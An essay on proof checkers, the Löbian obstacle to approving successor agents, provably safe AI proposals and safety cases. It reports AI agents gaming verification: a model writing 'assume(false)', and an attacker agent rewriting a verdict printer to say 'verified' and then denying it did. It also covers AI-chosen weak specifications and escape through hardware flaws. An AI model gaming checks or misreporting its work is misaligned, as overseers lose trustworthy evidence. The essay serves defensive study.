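A checker is reliable if two claims hold. The first is that the program follows its rules, so that if it accepts a proof of S, the rules do lead to S. The second is that the rules never lead to a falsehood. The first is an ordinary claim about a program, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving it in the checker's own logic. The second is the reflection principle, so proving it requires stronger assumptions than the rules supply.

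In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own roughly 400-line kernel. HOL Light could not prove its own logic consistent, so Harrison proved two similar results. With one extra axiom, HOL Light proves that its usual logic is consistent. Without it, HOL Light proves the consistency of a weaker logic, which lacks the axiom that there are infinitely many objects.

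The extra axiom provides a set large enough to model the full logic. Harrison proves a logic consistent by building a model of it, in which a set represents each type. In the weaker logic, every basic type can be finite, so all the types built from them are finite too, and any infinite set can hold them all. The full logic has an infinite basic type, together with the set of its subsets, the set of *their* subsets, and so on. HOL Light can't prove that any set is large enough to hold all of these. Ordinary set theory can, so few mathematicians would object to the axiom.

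Harrison's practical worry was variable names. Suppose a function ignores its input x and returns another variable, also called x but of a different type. If a user then makes the two types the same, careless substitution produces a function that returns its input. The kernel must rename a variable to prevent this, and almost all implementation bugs in this family of programs had involved renaming. Such bugs produce a contradiction whether or not the logic has an infinite type, so the proof about the weaker logic guards against them just as well, without an extra axiom.

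A bug in HOL Light might have let through a false proof that HOL Light is correct. Harrison replies that a bug nobody had seen elsewhere is unlikely to affect this particular proof, and that Isabelle can recheck it. The first reply holds only if the proof wasn't written to exploit a bug. Harrison's model also left out the rules for introducing definitions and most features of the programming language HOL Light is written in, including one that was a known weakness.

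*Candle* (2025) presents a clone of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. The clone's correctness theorem covers its machine code, so a corrupted compiler like Thompson's could go undetected only by affecting HOL4, the relative of HOL Light that checked the theorem. To prove the full logic consistent, researchers working in HOL4 have had to assume that a large enough universe of sets exists, which HOL4 can't prove without further axioms.

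Rocq has a more complicated logic. *Touring the MetaCoq Project (Invited Paper)* (Sozeau, 2021) describes a project, now called MetaRocq, to write a realistic type checker for Rocq in Rocq and prove that it accepts exactly what the rules allow. According to *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023), the proof assumes normalisation, which means roughly that every calculation in the type theory ends. Rocq can't prove this about its own full theory, because it would imply that the theory is consistent. In 1997 Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner did without this assumption by working with a smaller calculus, whose normalisation Rocq can prove.

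Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* could not assume normalisation for Lean, because some calculations in Lean's type theory never end, so its checker stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls. That limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib, and stopping is harmless because the checker accepts nothing when this happens. Carneiro has proved that the main part of the program follows the rules, assuming some conjectures about the type theory. The proof does not yet cover the function that adds new definitions and theorems, or inductive types, where the bug behind the fake Collatz disproof lay.

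Carneiro's 2019 thesis contained a proof that every expression in Lean has essentially one type, but one of its technical lemmas was wrong, so the result is now a conjecture. The thesis's argument that Lean is consistent doesn't need this result, but it relies on set theory with inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual ways of building sets. Ordinary set theory, if consistent, can't prove that any exist. Lean has gained features since 2019 that the argument doesn't directly cover.

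The verification exposed a soundness bug in Lean's kernel before it was finished. The kernel kept a 20-bit record of which variables in an expression were still unbound. If an expression was nested too deeply for the record, the program printed an error and carried on as if there were no such variables. Carneiro found the bug by trying and failing to prove a theorem about the code, then working backwards to an exploit. Recognizing the bug didn't require a position on inaccessible cardinals. Trusting the rules that the kernel implements is a separate problem. A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is consistent, but then somebody has to trust the stronger theory.

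### Approving a successor

The same limit affects a machine that may replace itself only if it can prove that the replacement is safe. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proof. Suppose that such an agent runs a power station and wants to build a faster successor that will also act only on proof. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, since the successor would then hardly be worth building. It needs a general argument:

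1. If the successor does something, the successor has proved that it is safe.
2. If the successor proves that something is safe, it is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does is safe.

Line 1 follows from the successor's design, and line 2 is the reflection principle for the successor's system. If the first agent and its successor both reason in T, then by Löb's theorem the first agent can prove line 2 only for actions it can already prove safe. This is the Löbian obstacle, and it also stops an agent from approving its own later self. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is harder than approving a single action because the first agent must endorse every judgement its successor might make.

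A stronger system can be used to justify trust in a weaker one. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀, and let each later theory add the reflection principle for the one before it. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, which can approve one in T₁, which can approve one in T₀. The agent in T₀ can't approve another that reasons in T₀. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would only postpone this. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the general pattern as a sequence of successively weaker theories.

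The simplest way around the problem is to have the successor submit its proofs instead of acting on them. The first agent then checks each proof and doesn't need to trust the successor in general, just as a kernel can check a proof without relying on the AI that wrote it. But the successor can't act alone, and the first agent has to keep up with it. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators* suggests a related compromise, in which some top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the system beneath it becomes very powerful. That may make desirable properties easier to prove, but the fixed level can't improve.

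Another way to justify trust is to make a stronger assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a reflection principle for HOL on top of Harrison's work, assuming a type about as large as an inaccessible cardinal. By Gödel's theorem, the logic they endorse must still be weaker in some respect than the one they use to endorse it, so this is one step down a chain of weakening logics. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify the next and none falls below a chosen strength. But Löb's theorem applies to every system in these sequences, so no agent gains unrestricted trust in its own proofs.

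One could also change the logic. Many standard models of knowledge include the axiom "if the agent knows S, then S" for every S. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these models become inconsistent once we add self-referential sentences. Löb's argument, with "the agent knows" in place of □, then implies that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this. Any such logic has to give up at least one of the argument's assumptions, such as the rule that agents know whatever they can prove, and each is attractive on its own.

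### Trust without proof

Agents can avoid the obstacle by accepting something less than proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 was designed to rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was worthwhile. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls this a proof-carrying gate. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, reports that recent coding agents that edit themselves instead favour changes that raise their scores on programming benchmarks. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, but Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do.

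Logical inductors are reasoners whose credences serve as prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to defer to its later beliefs, which is a more principled kind of trust. Roughly, its present credence in S, conditional on its credence in S being above 0.9 at some later date, is at least about 0.9. If it kept pricing S lower than this, a trader could profit by buying shares in S that count only if the later price is above 0.9, then selling them at that price.

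This resembles the reflection principle, with high credence in place of proof. It does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the inductor never has to prove that its later beliefs are true. As the number of days n grows, an inductor working from a consistent theory also becomes nearly certain that the theory yields no contradiction within 10^n symbols, or within any other length that a program can compute from n. But its credence that there is no contradiction of *any* length stays below 1 even in the limit, because the theory does not prove its own consistency.

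The inductor trusts its own later beliefs, but this trust does not extend to the actions of a successor with a different design, and it is guaranteed only in the long run. An agent deciding on a particular day whether to hand over the power station could not tell from these theorems whether its trust was already justified.

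## What can a proof about an advanced AI system establish?

Löb's theorem limits what a reasoner can prove about its own proofs, but people can still prove things about a system from outside. Several well-known researchers want developers to supply such proofs before deploying powerful AI. Such a proof shows that a system meets a formal specification within a mathematical model. Whether the system is safe then depends on how well the model matches the world and whether the specification matches what people want.

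### Two proposals

Checking a proof takes little computation, even when finding it is extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base a plan for controlling AI on this difference. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write a program, as long as it also supplies a proof that the program obeys certain rules. George Necula introduced this idea in the 1990s as "proof-carrying code".

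Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that runs only when given a proof. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA, and spread it with drones. Under the plan, the design program would release only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require their own proof, so the attack could fail at any stage.

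They expect that the programs people deploy this way will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn those algorithms into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a network learned to add and an automated tool wrote out its algorithm in Python. His team then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The proof is about the code, so anyone relying on it should run the code instead of the network.

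Both of them are also among the 17 authors of a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

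For a self-driving car, the world model might describe the car, the weather and how other road users behave. The specification might be a set of rules about collisions and lawful driving. The verifier would then show that the car never breaks the rules, or does so with at most a small probability. Without a world model, one could prove only that the program gives certain outputs for certain inputs. For example, one could prove that it commands the car to brake when a sensor reports an obstacle, but not that the car stops in time.

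Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. For example, a trained black-box simulator is a level 1 world model, a model that human experts have fully audited is level 3, and one proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics is level 4. Verifiers range from level 0 to 10, and most of the lower levels are kinds of testing. Strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can measure how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

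They want more than testing because tests can find failures but can't show that there are none. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A system that can tell when someone is testing it is even harder to evaluate.

### What people have proved so far

People have proved things about neural networks directly, but only about small networks or narrow properties. A small example shows why size matters. Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes max(0, x − y), another computes max(0, y − x), and the network outputs their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

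The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each quantity. Both hidden units lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the method doesn't account for the fact that the two units can't both be positive. We can get the tighter bound of 1 by splitting the problem into cases. If x ≥ y, the unit for y − x gives 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If x < y, the same argument works with x and y swapped.

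In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks from an experimental system for preventing collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 hidden units, and each unit can double the number of cases to check, so there could be 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. They used a solver that rules out most combinations early. One property they proved was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. This is useful to know, but people could state it in terms of a handful of input numbers, and the network was tiny compared with language models.

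Another approach is to shorten the proof by using an understanding of how the network works. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. Language models use the same type of network. If the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a prompt of 100 tokens has 10^500 possible inputs, so a proof about it has to be far shorter than a list of them. Gross and colleagues found that better explanations of a model gave tighter limits, but small errors that the explanations left out tended to compound.

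Much more has been proved about ordinary software and hardware. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports that in five weeks one person directing a group of AI agents produced a chain of proofs and checks from application code down to a chip design. The compiler is 5,067 lines of Lean, and the small operating system and its applications are 11,001. Lean checked proofs that the compiler correctly handles the constructs that control the order of execution. It also checked the routing schedule for a switching network on the chip, which goes back to a theorem Hickey published in 1990.

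The chain of proof is weaker closer to the hardware. AI agents wrote 22,679 lines of Verilog hardware code. Lean checked the step from the specification to some of the hardware designs, but after that the project relied on SAT solvers to check that successive versions of the design were equivalent. The version submitted on August 10 had 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit. Of these, 288 came from designs that Lean had checked, and the agents wrote the code for the other 614. Hickey later submitted a revised design, for which there is no such count yet. The chip does not exist yet and is due for delivery in May 2027.

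This is impressive for five weeks of one person's work, and Hickey carefully states which tool checked each link. But the proof covers only a modest processor that AI helped to design, and guarantees nothing about the behaviour of the AI agents or of any AI system that might run on such a chip.

Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the British government research agency ARIA, is the largest public attempt to realise Dalrymple's vision, and it has also changed direction. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally set out in early 2024 to show that frontier AI could be economically useful in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. In an interview with Dalrymple, ARIA (2025) explained that AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and broaden its toolkit for modelling and verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded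 AI* page adds that the programme has since moved the main focus of its applications from physical systems to cybersecurity. That seems sensible, because a computer program is much easier to model accurately than a hospital or a power grid.

### The model and the world

A perfect proof about a bad model doesn't protect anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and somebody has proved that the system meets its specification in the model, then it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

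(1 − ε)^n.

This is the same formula as for a chain of n proof steps, with model errors in place of checking errors. Suppose the model makes one prediction per second and has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each time. The formula then gives a probability of about 0.92 that the guarantee holds for a day, and only 0.07 that it holds for a 30-day month. As with the proof steps, these are only lower limits, because many errors do no harm.

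Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some of the proposals need models nobody has any idea how to build. Proving that a biological design is safe for humans, for example, would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. People don't know what much of human RNA does, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that even with a perfect theory of physics, we could not work out from the theory alone whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells that we have to learn by observation.

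One reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It can list everything a pedestrian might do, rather than predict a single action, and the verifier can check that the car is safe in every case. This works, but if the list includes people leaping in front of the car at any moment, a car may pass only if it hardly moves.

They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a plan can succeed with a model that is right most of the time if there is room for corrections, whereas a guarantee that limits the risk to one in a billion needs a model that is almost never wrong in a way that matters. Humans may also be unable to audit the AI's own model.

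Their best reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model those assumptions are at least written down. People can then test them, and the system can check whether they still hold while it runs. If a self-driving car detects that conditions no longer fit its model, it can switch to a simpler backup meant only to stop the car safely.

### Specifying what people want

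Suppose developers want to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. People also disagree about what counts as harm. The developers could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

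A common solution is to specify something easier to measure that usually goes along with what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the measure may stop tracking what people want once a capable system optimises for it. For example, a proof that a hospital system keeps recorded complications below 1% would still be correct if the system met that target by recording fewer of the complications that occur.

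Specifications can also fail in systems without advanced AI. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. As far as anyone knows, the flight-control software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. A formal proof that the software met them would not have prevented the crashes.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do. They also think that a whole system's behaviour is often easier to specify than that of its parts. For example, it is very hard to define formally what counts as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but fairly easy to state that a self-driving car must not hit one. AI could also help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. These points make narrow specifications look practical, but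 they don't make "never harm anyone" much easier to specify.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to build verified tools and software. But he objects to treating this as a substitute for making generally capable AI safe, partly because he doesn't think systems restricted in this way could compete with unrestricted ones.

### Bugs around verified software

People have been writing verified software for decades, so there is some evidence of how it fails. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. In 2011 researchers tested it and other compilers on huge numbers of random programs. They found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

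In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that keep several computers working together. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong answers. The bugs came from false assumptions behind the proofs, mostly where verified code met unverified code. For instance, a proof may rely on the unproved assumption that the operating system delivers a message in a certain form.

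A more recent case is lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break the program. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent would not know the code was verified, then asked the agent to look for faults. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on deliberately strange inputs.

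It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the unverified part that reads ZIP archives. Each archive states how large its contents are, and the program used that figure without checking it. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. An attacker could use this to make a service unavailable.

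The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. It computed this sum with 64-bit numbers, which go back to 0 after 2^64 − 1. If n is 2^64 − 1, the result is 23 instead of 2^64 + 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but allowed the program to write far more, which could overwrite other data.

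Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker's archive can come from another program. The theorem would also hold for a program that "compressed" data by leaving it unchanged, so lean-zip needs its other theorems too. The result is still good evidence that verification helps, since programs of this kind have a long history of memory faults and the agent found none where the proofs applied.

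Verification gives attackers reason to concentrate on whatever the proofs leave out, including the hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits in a neighbouring row. A proof that assumes memory keeps what the program stored doesn't rule this out. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro hope to extend proofs to the hardware. They are right that an AI can't do what is provably impossible, but the proof is about a description of the hardware, and an AI trying to escape would look for places where that description is wrong.

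### An AI that writes its own specification

If a person writes the specification and an AI writes the program and proof, the AI has to solve the problem it was given or find a flaw in the checking. If the AI also writes the specification, it can choose an easier problem. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts lists, and the AI specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. A careful reader would notice the missing requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, but a similar omission would be much harder to notice on page 200 of a specification for an operating system.

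A cruder trick is to add a false assumption, which verification languages allow and from which everything follows. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a model that learned in training to write "assume(false)", after which the verifier accepted whatever it produced.

Philipp's answer is a system that trusts no AI agent by default. A person decides what to build, AI agents write the specification, and the person reviews it. The system then freezes the specification so the agents writing the program can't change it. Other agents re-run all the tests, because an agent's report on its own work doesn't count as evidence. Each result comes with a list of everything people still have to trust.

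The system also doesn't rely on the tools that search for proofs being correct. Many verifiers translate a question about a program into a formula and use a solver to determine whether anything satisfies it. Anyone can check an example the solver finds, but if the solver reports that none exists, the user has nothing to inspect. Philipp's system therefore requires the solver to supply a proof of its answer. For most kinds of proof, two separately written checkers, both verified, can examine it. The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust, and no human reviewed the code or the proofs. The system certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 program packages, which include its own three main checkers.

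Philipp then planted faults to see which safeguards would catch them. The verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the tools that enforced the rules had six gaps. For example, they stopped agents from changing a frozen specification in an editor but not with ordinary shell commands. In an earlier trial, an agent playing an attacker changed the function that prints the verdict so that, with a certain setting, it printed "verified" for a proof the checker had rejected. The agent stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

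Philipp closed these gaps, but a specification can still permit unwanted behavior. The specification for one checker required only that it never accept a false proof. A checker that secretly copied its input to an attacker would satisfy this, and so would one that rejected good proofs whenever it detected a hidden signal. Philipp concludes that specifications are the main remaining risk and that no tool can check whether they are adequate. Almost all the agents used the same AI model, so a reviewing agent may misunderstand a specification in the same way as the agent that wrote it.

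Hickey has a partial remedy for specifications that are too hard to read. His agents restate each one in simpler terms, and Lean checks that the original implies the restatement. A reader who understands the restatement correctly may underestimate what the agents proved, but can't overestimate it. This helps prevent misreading, but it doesn't help with a requirement that everyone forgot.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

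Suppose that a developer has a world model, a specification and a proof, and that together they put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why the chance of a disaster is probably much higher. Let X stand for the disaster and A for the claim that the argument is sound. The one-in-a-billion figure is P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The probability that people actually care about is

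P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

If the argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and disaster would then have a 1% chance, this gives

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001,

or about 0.00001. That is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

Earlier, the same kind of sum showed that a theorem can be more credible than its proof. Here it gives a higher probability of disaster than the argument does, because the system could be dangerous if the argument fails. The table shows how the result changes when we vary one figure at a time.

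| Change | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| Sound argument would give one in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of a flaw falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 1 in a million |
| Chance of disaster after a flaw falls from 1% to 0.1% | 1 in a million |

Lowering the probability of disaster that the argument derives makes almost no difference to the overall risk. Making the argument more reliable helps much more, as does keeping precautions that would still work if it failed, such as limiting what the system can access. If a developer drops those precautions because it has a proof, it raises P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument fails, and the proof could even make disaster more likely overall.

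Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about an argument can, in general, lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. But when an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other estimate would be higher.

An estimate of a 0.1% chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of papers in a medical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite hospital studies suggesting that about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong, even though the calculations are simple and a patient's life may depend on them.

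Machine checking removes only some of these errors. Ord and colleagues divide a sound argument into an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, and multiply the three probabilities. Suppose the theory is adequate with probability 0.999, the model with probability 0.99 if the theory is, and the calculations are correct with probability 0.999. These figures are invented, but it is reasonable to worry most about the model. The chance of a flaw is then

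1 − 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.0120.

If a proof assistant makes the calculations practically certain, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.0110, which is still 92% of the original chance. A second argument would help more if it were independent, but two proofs that use the same world model will both fail if the model is wrong.

### Arguments that include their doubts

Engineers in other fields rarely rely on a proof alone. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has some important property, and a safety case is an assurance case about safety. In an assurance case, developers might argue that a program is correct because they tested it adequately and the version they tested is the one in use. Test results would support the first reason, and version records would support the second.

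Rushby argues that the reasoning in such a case should be deductive, so that the main claim must be true if the claims below it are. All the doubt is then about the evidence, where people can try to measure it. For example, a developer that has dealt with every hazard on a list might argue that its aircraft is therefore safe. This argument isn't valid, since the list may be incomplete. The developer should add the claim that the list is complete and give evidence for it, such as how carefully people searched for hazards and how well their search method has worked before.

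Reviewers then look for what Rushby calls defeaters, which are claims that would make the argument unjustified if true. Formal verification is one kind of evidence, and it has defeaters too. The theorem prover might be unsound, as the kernel bugs of 2026 showed, or the program in use might differ from the verified one.

If the reasoning is deductive, the doubt about a claim is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims that support it. The same rule limited the risk of error in a long proof. Rushby warns that people have to estimate most of these doubts by judgment, and that a study of 12 methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases found that all could give implausible results.

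It may seem strange that anyone certifies aircraft software this way, since a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the lifetime of a whole type of aircraft. That can mean 100 million flights or more. Rushby explains it with a formula from Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo. Let p be the probability that the software has no faults, and f the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does have faults. The probability of n flights without a failure is

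p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)^n.

If p is the probability that the software has no faults, the chance of completing n flights without a failure is never less than p, however large n is. Suppose p is 0.9, and let f be the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. If f is one in a million, the chance of completing 100 million flights without a failure is almost exactly 0.9, because faulty software would almost certainly fail at some point. If f is one in a billion, the chance is about 0.99. Experience can also raise the chance. Once p is above 0.9 and the aircraft have completed a tenth of their flights without a failure, the chance of completing the rest is well above 0.9, even on the most pessimistic assumptions about f.

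An assurance case for aircraft software only has to make people fairly confident that the software has no faults. It doesn't have to show that the chance of failure is one in a billion, because a growing record of safe flights provides the remaining evidence. Such a case claims less than a proof of safety and is easier to believe.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, meaning safety arguments based on evidence, for its own models. It also requires a review before its staff can use a model that has been in research, and another before release. A proof about the system that contains a model could be useful evidence in a safety case, as long as the case also gives evidence for the world model and the specification.

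AI developers are in a much weaker position than aircraft makers. Rushby notes that no civil aircraft has had a catastrophic failure because of software that met the strictest certification standard, and he suggests building new safety cases on methods with a similar record. Safety cases for advanced AI have no comparable record, and a developer may replace a model before it has built one up. Rushby also points out that machine-learned software is opaque and often works in surroundings that nobody can fully describe in advance. He suggests gathering some of the evidence while the system is running, which would let people notice false assumptions they missed when writing the case.
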